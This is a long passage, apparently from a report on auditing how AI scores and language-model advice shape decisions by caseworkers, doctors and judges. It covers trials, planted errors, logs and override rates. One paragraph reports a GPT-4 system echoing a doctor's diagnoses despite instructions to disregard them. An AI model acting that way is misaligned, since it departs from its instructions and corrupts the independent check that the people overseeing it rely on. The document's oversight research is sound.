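The intensive-care unit also required a second nurse to check each drug before the infusion began, and both nurses signed on paper. Furniss and colleagues found that the check sometimes didn't happen or happened after the infusion had started. The two nurses often checked together, although an independent check would be more likely to reveal a mistake that the first nurse had convinced herself was correct. When an experienced nurse gave a low-risk drug, the check could be brief and done mainly to meet the requirement.

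Two signatures look the same after any of these checks. They are about as informative as the supervisor's signature on a refusal in the housing office, which shows that she approved it but not whether she read the file.

How thoroughly nurses checked depended largely on whether someone felt uneasy. A nurse might insist on a fuller check if a colleague was new or visibly stressed, or if the drug was dangerous, and a nurse unsure of her own work might ask for one. An auditor who visits while a supervisor is reviewing a trainee's refusals may therefore see far more care than usual, so she also needs to watch routine cases.

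Furniss and colleagues avoided calling these variations errors and left out SHERPA's failure types. They reasoned that a quick check can have benefits elsewhere, for example by allowing a nurse to return to a very sick patient. This makes it easier to learn why people depart from a rule, but it doesn't show whether the quick check is good enough. An auditor still has to find out how often a second person would catch a wrong dose or a wrong score.

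In an earlier study, Furniss, Lyons and colleagues observed departures from local policy on infusions across several English hospital trusts and held focus groups with clinical staff about the causes. Observation can show how often people depart from a rule, and staff can explain why.

The trusts' rules and practices also differed. For example, some hospitals required only a single check for some drugs. The same action could therefore comply with policy in one hospital and breach it in another, so an auditor comparing several offices has to read each office's rules before counting departures from them.

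### Call screeners with a risk score

Child-welfare agencies are a closer parallel to the housing office because some have given staff a numerical score for each case. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers at a US agency who decide whether to investigate reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The workers used a statistical risk model that predates today's chat assistants.

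The workers compared the score with what they knew about the family and the report, much of which the model couldn't take into account. How much they relied on the score also depended on what they believed the tool could do, and many of those beliefs came from experience with it. Some were aware that the model estimated a long-term risk, while they often had to decide whether a child was safe now.

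The workers also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the score. This pressure is hard to discover from documents, which may accurately describe workers as free to disagree. It also affects how an auditor should interpret agreement, since a worker may follow a score because she finds it convincing or because contradicting it is troublesome. Auditors can use statistical analysis of past decisions to measure how often workers followed the score, but separating those two reasons this way is harder.

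The reason caseworkers follow a score affects how an office can reduce its influence. Suppose caseworkers in the housing office must write a page of justification whenever they grant an application that scored below 60. If the extra page deters them, the office could reduce the score's influence by dropping the requirement, without changing the tool. If they believe the score is more reliable than their own judgement, dropping the page will achieve little, and the office would need to show them cases in which the score was wrong.

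### Newer tools in clinical work

Interviews about more recent clinical tools suggest that AI outputs can enter decisions through note-writing, which an auditor could easily dismiss as paperwork. An ambient AI scribe listens to a conversation and drafts a clinical note from it. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, one senior doctor called daily documentation a painful process but added that "it also helps me to crystallize my thinking". Writing the note was part of how this doctor reached an overall assessment of the patient.

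Another senior doctor thought that an AI scribe could turn the unit's structured ward-round discussions into a clear assessment and plan. That could help colleagues who described leaving gaps in their notes for lack of time or finishing them at home. But a doctor who receives a finished assessment may check its wording without working through the reasoning needed to write one. The software would then influence the decision, even though its official task was to save typing.

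That possibility rests on what a few doctors said. The opposite could also happen, since a doctor who no longer has to type might spend the time with the patient and think more carefully. An auditor could look for signs of either by observing whether doctors ever change the assessment itself when they handle drafts, or only correct names and doses.

In the housing office, a tool that drafts the caseworker's note would raise the same question. The caseworker may not know quite why she wants to refuse an application until she tries to write down her reasons, and sometimes trying may change her mind. If a draft is already on the screen, she may never try to write the reasons herself.

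Interviews can also leave it unclear which outputs come from AI. *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews with 14 nurses, 12 of whom agreed that AI can help reduce missed care. One nurse described an intelligent pump that reported a dosing mistake and prevented the dose from reaching the patient. The researchers caution that comments about saving time describe perceived possibilities, which the study did not measure.

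The nurses' examples included predictive alerts, barcode scanning and pump safeguards, some of which are conventional software. The pumps in the English unit, for example, could stop a dangerous dose just by comparing it with a stored limit. A nurse who is asked whether she uses AI may therefore say yes because she uses a barcode scanner, or say no even though she sees a predictive alert every day. It is safer for the auditor to ask to see the last alert that changed what she did, and then ask the supplier how the device produced it.

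## Experiments that measure whether an output changes a decision

An observer who sees a caseworker read a score of 34 and refuse the household can't see what she would have decided without the score. Experimenters create that missing comparison, mostly with four designs that they use to answer different questions.

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the output in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest | How does seeing the output change decisions on average? | It doesn't identify the individual cases that changed |
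| Record a judgement, show the output, record the final judgement | Which cases changed, and how far? | Committing to a first judgement may alter how people use the output |
| Plant wrong outputs | How often do people accept an error? | It is hard to justify in real cases |
| Vary whether the person or the system judges first | Does the order change the decision? | Small differences need a large sample |

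### Hiding the score in half the cases

Suppose the housing office hides the score in 500 of its 1,000 applications, chosen by lottery. Caseworkers refuse 30% of applicants when they see the score and 24% when they don't. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so the 6-percentage-point gap estimates the score's net effect on refusals. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, so even a full year of applications only just rules out an effect of zero.

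The net effect doesn't reveal how many decisions the score changed. Let *a* be the share of applications that caseworkers refuse only if they see the score, and *b* the share they refuse only if they don't. The experiment measures

*a* − *b* = 30% − 24% = 6%.

If *a* is 6% and *b* is 0, the score changed 6% of decisions, all from approval to refusal. If *a* is 16% and *b* is 10%, it changed 26%. The same figures would also fit a score that changed 54% of decisions, if no applicant would be refused under both conditions.

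An auditor needs to know which of these is true because the two cases affect different people. If the score were always displayed, the first office would refuse 60 households a year because of it. The second would refuse 160 because of it and give grants to 100 others it would otherwise have turned down. If *a* and *b* were equal, the net effect would be zero, and an auditor who looked only at refusal rates might conclude that nobody used the tool.

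The auditor can learn more by comparing high and low scores separately, if the tool still calculates the scores it hides. Suppose 40% of applicants score below 60. Caseworkers refuse 70% of these applicants when the score is shown and 30% when it is hidden. They refuse 3.3% of the other applicants when the score is shown and 20% when it is hidden. The overall refusal rates are 30% with the score shown and 24% with it hidden, but the separate comparisons reveal that showing the score changed at least 16% of all decisions from approval to refusal and at least 10% from refusal to approval.

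### Judges with and without a risk score

Two American trials used this design with the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation to the judge, who decides whether to require cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The shares of cases in which judges required cash bail, calculated from the two papers' figures, were as follows:

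| Recommendation | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% | 79.8% | 71.9% |
| Cash bail or another stricter measure | 43.3% | 51.6% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |

In Dane County, the recommendation led to more bail where it was strict and less where it was lenient. These changes nearly cancelled out overall, but they raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5%. If the estimate is right, the recommendation changed at least one decision in 20, and possibly many more.

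Judges in Utah were much harsher than the recommendations. Seeing a lenient recommendation made them somewhat less harsh, while a strict one made little difference. They decided from paper files without a hearing, so they had less information besides the recommendation than the judge in Wisconsin did.

Although agreement increased, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. They estimated that following the recommendation every time would have increased unnecessary bail. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Dane County figures show that a modest average effect can hide a larger number of changed decisions.

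### Choosing what to randomise

In the housing office, a caseworker who sees scores for half the cases may learn which features lead to high scores and apply that knowledge to the other half. The scores would then influence cases in which they were hidden, and the experiment would underestimate their effect.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by randomising larger units. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial in which child-protection workers discussed each referral as a group. A social worker looked up the risk scores and read them aloud, and the note keeper usually wrote them down. The researchers randomised households, so a family that was referred again stayed in the same trial arm. This also kept scores from earlier referrals out of the notes on families whose scores were hidden. In a previous trial, researchers had randomised teams by day. Families who were referred again were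 randomised again each time, which made them more likely to have their scores shown at some point.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of language-model advice in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, because they thought the officers couldn't realistically switch between working with and without the advice. They had to exclude 306 patients who saw officers from both groups. If the housing office randomised its caseworkers and had only 12, one unusually lenient person could noticeably shift the result.

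### Before and after the advice

An auditor can see individual changes if the caseworker records a judgement, then sees the score and records a final judgement. When both judgements and the advice are numbers on one scale, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a caseworker first rates a household's need at 40. The tool rates it at 80, and she changes her rating to 60. The weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the tool's rating. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her original rating, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the tool's.

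If the advice equals her initial rating, the measure's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though the advice may have made her more confident. If the two are close, a small change in her rating can produce an implausibly large weight. With an initial rating of 40, advice of 42 and a final rating of 46, the weight is 3. The weight can also be negative. If she responds to advice of 80 by lowering her rating from 40 to 30, it is −0.25. An analyst can limit all values to the range from 0 to 1, but this hides the cases in which people moved away from the advice.

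Averages can also mislead. If half the caseworkers ignore the score and the other half copy it, the average weight is 0.5, though no caseworker gave the score half weight. And the same weight can change one decision but not another. If an office grants every case rated 60 or higher, a move from 40 to 60 changes the outcome, but a move from 10 to 30 doesn't.

A caseworker might also change her rating because she looked at the file twice. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports related weaknesses in its before-and-after study of 42 doctors, who diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on one day and couldn't consult reference works in between. To separate the score's effect from that of a second look, the office could show the score after a random half of the first judgements and ask for a final rating every time. It would then know the score's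 average effect and which ratings changed.

### Doctors who changed their answers

The weight-of-advice measure doesn't work for a choice between diagnoses, so researchers count changed answers instead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again.

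Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a net gain of 11.8 points. Of the 736 answers, 110 (14.9%) went from wrong to right and 23 (3.1%) went from right to wrong. Comparing only average accuracy would not have shown that some correct answers became wrong.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across an important 25% threshold. These switches corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

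### When the output is text

If a tool drafts the caseworker's note, there may be no number to compare. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, measured how much of a language model's output people used in a financial valuation task. Their measure combined similarity of meaning, word overlap and matching numbers. It can detect copied figures even when the user has rewritten the surrounding sentences. But it measures agreement between two texts, and the user might have written the same thing without the tool. It could also miss a draft's influence on someone who rejects it but then considers a possibility it raised.

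A randomised group without the tool helps with the first problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a field trial in which researchers used a classifier to try to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the patient. The classifier did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in five clinical areas, including diagnosis and treatment. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors didn't adopt the model's content directly. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot changed no decisions, because a classifier detects systematic differences and could miss changes that vary from patient to patient.

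### Planted errors

To measure automation bias, researchers plant wrong outputs and count how often people accept them. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms rated correctly was as follows:

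| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the errors better than the others, but even they were right less than half the time.

More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of training about AI. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70%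 of the doctors in each group consulted the model.

The 14-point difference is an average across all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three cases without them, the drop in the other three was about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, because every doctor had access to some advice. Part of the gap may come from help that the second group never received. To separate harmful advice from missing help, an auditor needs a third group with no AI output.

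### Letting the person judge first

The best recent trial gives partial evidence on whether the caseworker would make better decisions if the housing office showed her the score only after she had saved her note. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomised 70 American doctors to see a customised GPT-4 system's analysis either before or after forming their own. The system then compared the two analyses and criticised both.

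Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they judged first. The difference wasn't significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The doctors who judged first scored 75% before they saw the AI's answer, but the trial had no separate group working without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

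The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, so doctors who stayed close to its answers usually benefited. Staying close to a less accurate system could do harm, so this result doesn't mean that offices should show the score first. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show whether judging first protects people from bad advice. Even in the group that judged first, scores on the actionable parts fell after the AI's advice in 8% of cases.

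The order also affected the AI. When the doctor went first, she pasted her own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of cases, the system's list, which was meant to be independent, then included all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The system sometimes followed her despite instructions to disregard her view. A caseworker who writes her own note first should therefore not show it to any language model she wants to use as a check.

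### Neglect of correct advice

People also fail by ignoring correct advice. Chanda and colleagues measured how often the same doctors ignored correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. Doctors adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They therefore made both mistakes at nearly the same rate, a little over a third. But the model was right in 171 of these disagreements and the doctors in only 48, so doctors ignored correct advice more often overall.

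Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial neglected the tool's advice even more. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits, describes how the tool shows a green, yellow or red signal at points such as diagnosis and treatment. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, which require the clinician to look again. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' choice justified in only 28.4%. But they were judging from records, and an officer may have known something about the patient that wasn't in them.

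This may help explain why patients did no better. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference still wasn't significant. However, experts found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had the tool. The tool therefore influenced what officers wrote, but prescribing and the management of high blood pressure didn't clearly change. An auditor could have missed this influence by looking only at patients' outcomes, or exaggerated it by looking only at the notes.

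Earlier evidence also suggested that doctors neglected AI advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. One proposed explanation was that the doctors lacked skill in prompting, so some may never have received the correct advice they appeared to ignore. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2025 trial on managing patients found that access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores, though they took longer.

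### Explanations, warnings and training

The evidence that explanations reduce automation bias is poor, although they are a popular remedy. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. In another study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

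Sources have a similar effect. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases when they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34.0% when they thought none did. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 34.8% of cases when they thought a source supported the advice, and in 92.0% when they thought none did. The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomise the sources, so the doctors' opinion of an answer may have affected how they judged its sources. Relying on the sources was still reasonable, because the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% otherwise.

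Warnings look more promising when they point to particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

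The researchers tested the general figure and the specific warnings together, so it isn't clear which helped. They averaged the ratings from three language models of different families. Such models may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one they would all make. A housing office would have the same problem if it checked its tool with other tools trained on similar records.

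Training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from errors. All of them had completed the training, so the result doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Making disagreement easier may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when each correction took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. The finding about effort supports the concern about the Swedish recruitment tool, whose ranking was easier to accept than to change. An office could test this by randomly waiving the page of justification that caseworkers must write when they depart from a score.

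### Artificial cases and short exposure

Most of the evidence on planted errors comes from written cases completed in about an hour. Everett and colleagues point out that such cases leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone else has already questioned and examined the patient. Written cases may also favour language models, whose training data often include text in the same form. In the housing office, a written case would already contain the eviction date, which a real caseworker might have to phone the landlord to find out.

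The error rates are artificial too. Researchers made half of the recommendations wrong in each of the two ChatGPT trials, and 30% wrong in the main part of the mammography experiment. A tool that is wrong that often would probably lose its users' trust within weeks. Real errors may be much rarer, and people who have seen 200 sound scores in a row may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who suspects a deliberate error. The experiments could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often people accept an error in daily work.

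Short trials also miss slow changes. A caseworker may start out sceptical, learn over six months which scores to distrust, or stop reading files properly once the scores seem reliable. Field trials can follow such changes, but Lepine and colleagues note that researchers in the field often see only the finished work, whereas in a laboratory they can watch how people produce it. The housing office could sensibly combine a long trial in which the score is randomly hidden with a few sessions in which caseworkers talk through past cases.

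### The ethics of hiding or falsifying an output

If the score helps caseworkers notice urgent cases, a household could lose its home because the score was hidden. This objection to hiding it is weaker when nobody knows whether the score helps. In trials, the Dane County recommendations didn't measurably improve the judge's accuracy and the Kenyan advice didn't measurably reduce treatment failures, though a court or clinic might well have assumed beforehand that its tool improved decisions. Showing an untested score to every caseworker also carries risk, and it leaves no comparison group for measuring the score's effect.

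An office that is introducing the tool gradually can lower the risk by choosing at random which teams receive it first, so that nobody loses something they already had. It can also set a rule in advance for stopping the trial if one group does clearly worse, or compare two kinds of advice instead of advice with none. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes a Swiss trial of the last kind, in which each refugee case received either an algorithmic recommendation for placement or one made in the usual way. A computer assigned each case at random after officers had confirmed that it was eligible, and the officers never learned which kind of recommendation it received. Two American universities' ethics boards approved the trial, and a Swiss commission accepted one of the approvals.

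That design shows which recommendation leads to better results, but not how much officers rely on recommendations, since they received one in every case.

Planting errors in live applications is much harder to defend, because a caseworker who accepts a false score of 20 may refuse a family that qualifies. The office can use closed cases instead, with the names changed. If caseworkers know a session contains wrong scores, they will probably check more carefully than usual. The office could tell them at the start of the year that it will occasionally add test cases to their lists, without revealing which ones. It could then intercept the resulting letters before anyone posts them.

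## Logs and other records of deployed systems

An office that can't run an experiment may still have months of records from ordinary work. These records cover many real applications, and nobody has to hide a score or plant an error to get them. But engineers often set up logs to find technical faults, so the logs may leave out information an auditor needs.

### What a log needs to contain

To reconstruct one decision in the housing office, an auditor needs five things:

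| Item | Example | Question she can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| The output as it appeared, and the tool's version | Score of 34, version 2.1 | What did the caseworker see? |
| When it appeared, and to whom | 9.02, caseworker 7 | Did the output reach her before she decided? |
| What else was on the screen | Score in red, eviction date hidden | Could something else have prompted the decision? |
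| What the person did next | Opened the file at 9.03 | Did she check the output? |
| The final decision and its reasons | Refusal at 9.05, "limited evidence of urgency" | Did she follow the output, and on what grounds? |

The log has to store the score itself, because recalculating it later may give a different number if the vendor has updated the tool or a clerk has corrected the household's arrears. It should also record the rest of the screen. In the child-protection trial described in *Better Together?*, the display emphasised the highest score among the children in a referral and charted how often children at each score entered foster care. A log of only the score would omit the chart, which might have swayed the worker.

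Developers also choose whether to log only metadata, such as the time and type of each event, or the full content. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes this choice in its questions for developers. Metadata might show that a tool produced a summary at 9.02, but only the full text would show that the summary left out the eviction date. Another of its questions is whether the system logs its calls to general-purpose AI components, including their versions. If a summariser relies on another company's model, its summaries could change when that model is updated, even if the summariser's own version number stays the same.

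*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes an unusually detailed sample record. An AI system labeling an equipment fault rates a faulty sensor (0.91) slightly above a faulty linkage (0.84). The reviewer rejects one argument for the sensor because it doesn't apply to this serial number. She adds a note that replacing the sensor didn't help, and approves the linkage as the label. The record contains the ratings before and after her review, the order of her actions, her reasons and a reference to the evidence she had. An auditor could see from it that a person changed the result, and why.

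*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares published log formats and reports that none combines the context of a decision with human overrides and timing.

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) reads the AI Act as setting no minimum log content for any Annex III use except remote biometric identification. Mahale also argues that the Omnibus postponed the logging duty but not the Article 86 right to an explanation, which on that reading has applied since August 2026.

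### Agreement rates and silent periods

Suppose caseworkers match the tool in 920 of 1,000 cases when they can see the score. This agreement rate alone doesn't show how much the score influences their decisions.

Some of the matches would occur by chance. If the tool and the caseworkers each favour a grant in 60% of cases, they would agree in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases even if their choices were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

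κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.83.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. But kappa would still be 0.83 if every caseworker had reached the same decisions without looking at the score.

An auditor learns more from a silent period, when the tool calculates and stores its scores but nobody sees them. Suppose caseworkers match the hidden scores in 860 of 1,000 cases. Showing the score then seems to have shifted a net 60 decisions per 1,000 towards the tool (95% confidence interval about 33 to 87). As in a randomised trial, more decisions may have changed than the net figure suggests, here up to 220 (140 towards the tool and 80 away from it).

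Hospitals already run silent periods, mainly to test a model's accuracy before it can affect patients. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in Britain's National Health Service that did the same, under the name "shadow mode". If these hospitals also kept the clinicians' decisions, they would have a baseline for measuring the model's influence once clinicians could see its outputs. Practice varies widely, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a lack of clear guidelines for such trials.

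If an office skipped the silent period, the auditor can run the tool on old cases and compare the results with what people decided before they had the tool. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues did this in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025), at a Spanish public hospital that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. Four general practitioners (GPs) examine retinal photographs and refer some patients to an ophthalmologist. Since July 2020, they have seen an AI tool's proposal before assessing the images. The researchers, who had built the tool, compared 19,828 patients screened before that date with 22,962 screened afterwards. Agreement between the GPs and the tool, measured by kappa, rose from 0.2 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023.

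The tool probably influenced the GPs, but image quality also differed between the two periods. The tool classed 12.2% of cases as unreadable in 2019, 20.9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023, and it proposes a referral whenever an image is unreadable. If the GPs were reluctant to refer such cases, agreement would have risen by 2023 simply because there were fewer of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because one GP's kappa rose from 0.05 in 2019 to between 0.20 and 0.32 after the tool arrived, even in the years with the worst images.

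Outside events can also make one period differ from another. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. A tool's influence may also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Stevenson found in 2018 that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. An auditor who compared one silent month with the first month of visible scores would miss such drift. Alternating silent and visible weeks over a year would reduce both problems.

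### A fault that displayed wrong scores

Accidents sometimes create comparisons that would be unethical to arrange. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, United States, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. It labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

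The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into some scores, often zeros in place of real values. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

Staff investigated about 45% of reports before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. But the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, and fell among low- and moderate-risk reports.

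Staff also used their own judgment when the scores were wrong. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label because of the fault. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They still had the call itself and the original records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so staff hired later might not do as well.

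When the correct label was "mandatory", staff investigated about the same share of reports whatever score the screen showed. This makes it hard to explain why the share rose to 71% when the tool arrived. The tool may have prompted staff to search the records more carefully in general, or something else may have changed, although the researchers knew of no new policy or shift in the type of calls.

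The study was possible because the county's data included the scores that staff had actually seen. The researchers couldn't have reproduced the fault afterwards.

### Override rates

The override rate is the share of cases in which a person departs from the AI's output. A high rate doesn't show whether people's judgement was good, though a manager may take it as proof that their judgement was independent.

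*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large US city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). A single combined override rate would not show this difference.

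To evaluate the overrides, the researchers compared how often released defendants missed court or were arrested again with how often this would have happened if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, the researchers estimated it from the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released far more people than others. On this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor couldn't have used override rates to tell which judges did better than the algorithm.

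Medicine has many more figures, though they often come from alerts that apply fixed rules rather than AI. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can turn overriding into a habit.

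Clinicians may have good reasons for overriding many automated warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. The paper's figures imply that they overrode 60% of warnings for patients who had taken such a drug before, and about 4% for everyone else. A rheumatologist may dismiss a warning because she knows that her patient tolerates the drug.

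Some alerts also fire when they shouldn't. In one example from *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a prompt meant for hospital admissions appeared when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. Dismissing it counts as an override in the log but has nothing to do with clinical judgement.

An auditor therefore has to read a sample of the cases behind the rate, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends. At the Spanish hospital, an ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases in which a GP had rejected the tool's proposal to refer the patient. Without seeing the earlier verdicts, the ophthalmologist judged that 306 of the cases (93%) did need a referral. Pinto and colleagues chose cases that the GPs had graded as mild disease, so the figure doesn't apply to every rejected proposal.

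### Reading time, edits and differences between staff

The time a person takes to accept an output is more informative when it is very short. A caseworker who confirms a refusal eight seconds after opening a 40-page file has not read it in that session, though she may have read it the day before. If she takes ten minutes, she may have been reading the file or talking to a colleague about another case.

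The number of edits to an AI draft is also a weak measure of how much a person changed its substance. Correcting a dozen spelling mistakes in a drafted case note counts as more edits than inserting "not" before "urgent", which reverses the assessment. An auditor can compare saved versions of the note to separate changes to facts, reasons and recommendations from changes of wording. A lack of edits doesn't show whether anyone read the draft, because it may have needed no changes.

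Differences between staff are easiest to interpret when cases are assigned at random. The four GPs screened random cases from the same patients, yet the share of the tool's referral proposals they followed ranged from 23% to 87%. Pinto and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the GPs' own criteria. In the housing office, by contrast, a caseworker who gets all the urgent evictions may depart from the score more often because her cases are unusual.

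A combined figure also depends on how many cases each person handles. The GP who followed 23% of the referral proposals screened 10,543 of the 22,962 cases after the tool arrived. If that GP had left, the hospital's agreement rate would have risen even if the others had behaved the same.

### Reconstructing the sequence of steps

Process mining uses the timestamps in a log to reconstruct how people worked. Each entry needs at least a case number, the name of a step and a time. The software sorts the entries for each case by time, counts how often one step directly follows another and draws the result as a diagram. An analyst can then compare the diagram with the procedure in the manual.

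In the housing office, where the manual puts the file before the score, suppose the log of 1,000 cases contains these sequences:

| Sequence | Cases |
|---|---|
| View score, open file, decide | 640 |
| View score, decide | 210 |
| Open file, view score, decide | 100 |
| View score, decide, open file | 50 |

Caseworkers followed the manual in only 100 cases. In 260 cases, the caseworker decided without first opening the file, and in 50 of these she opened it afterwards, perhaps to find reasons for her note. The auditor now knows which caseworkers to interview and which cases to ask about.

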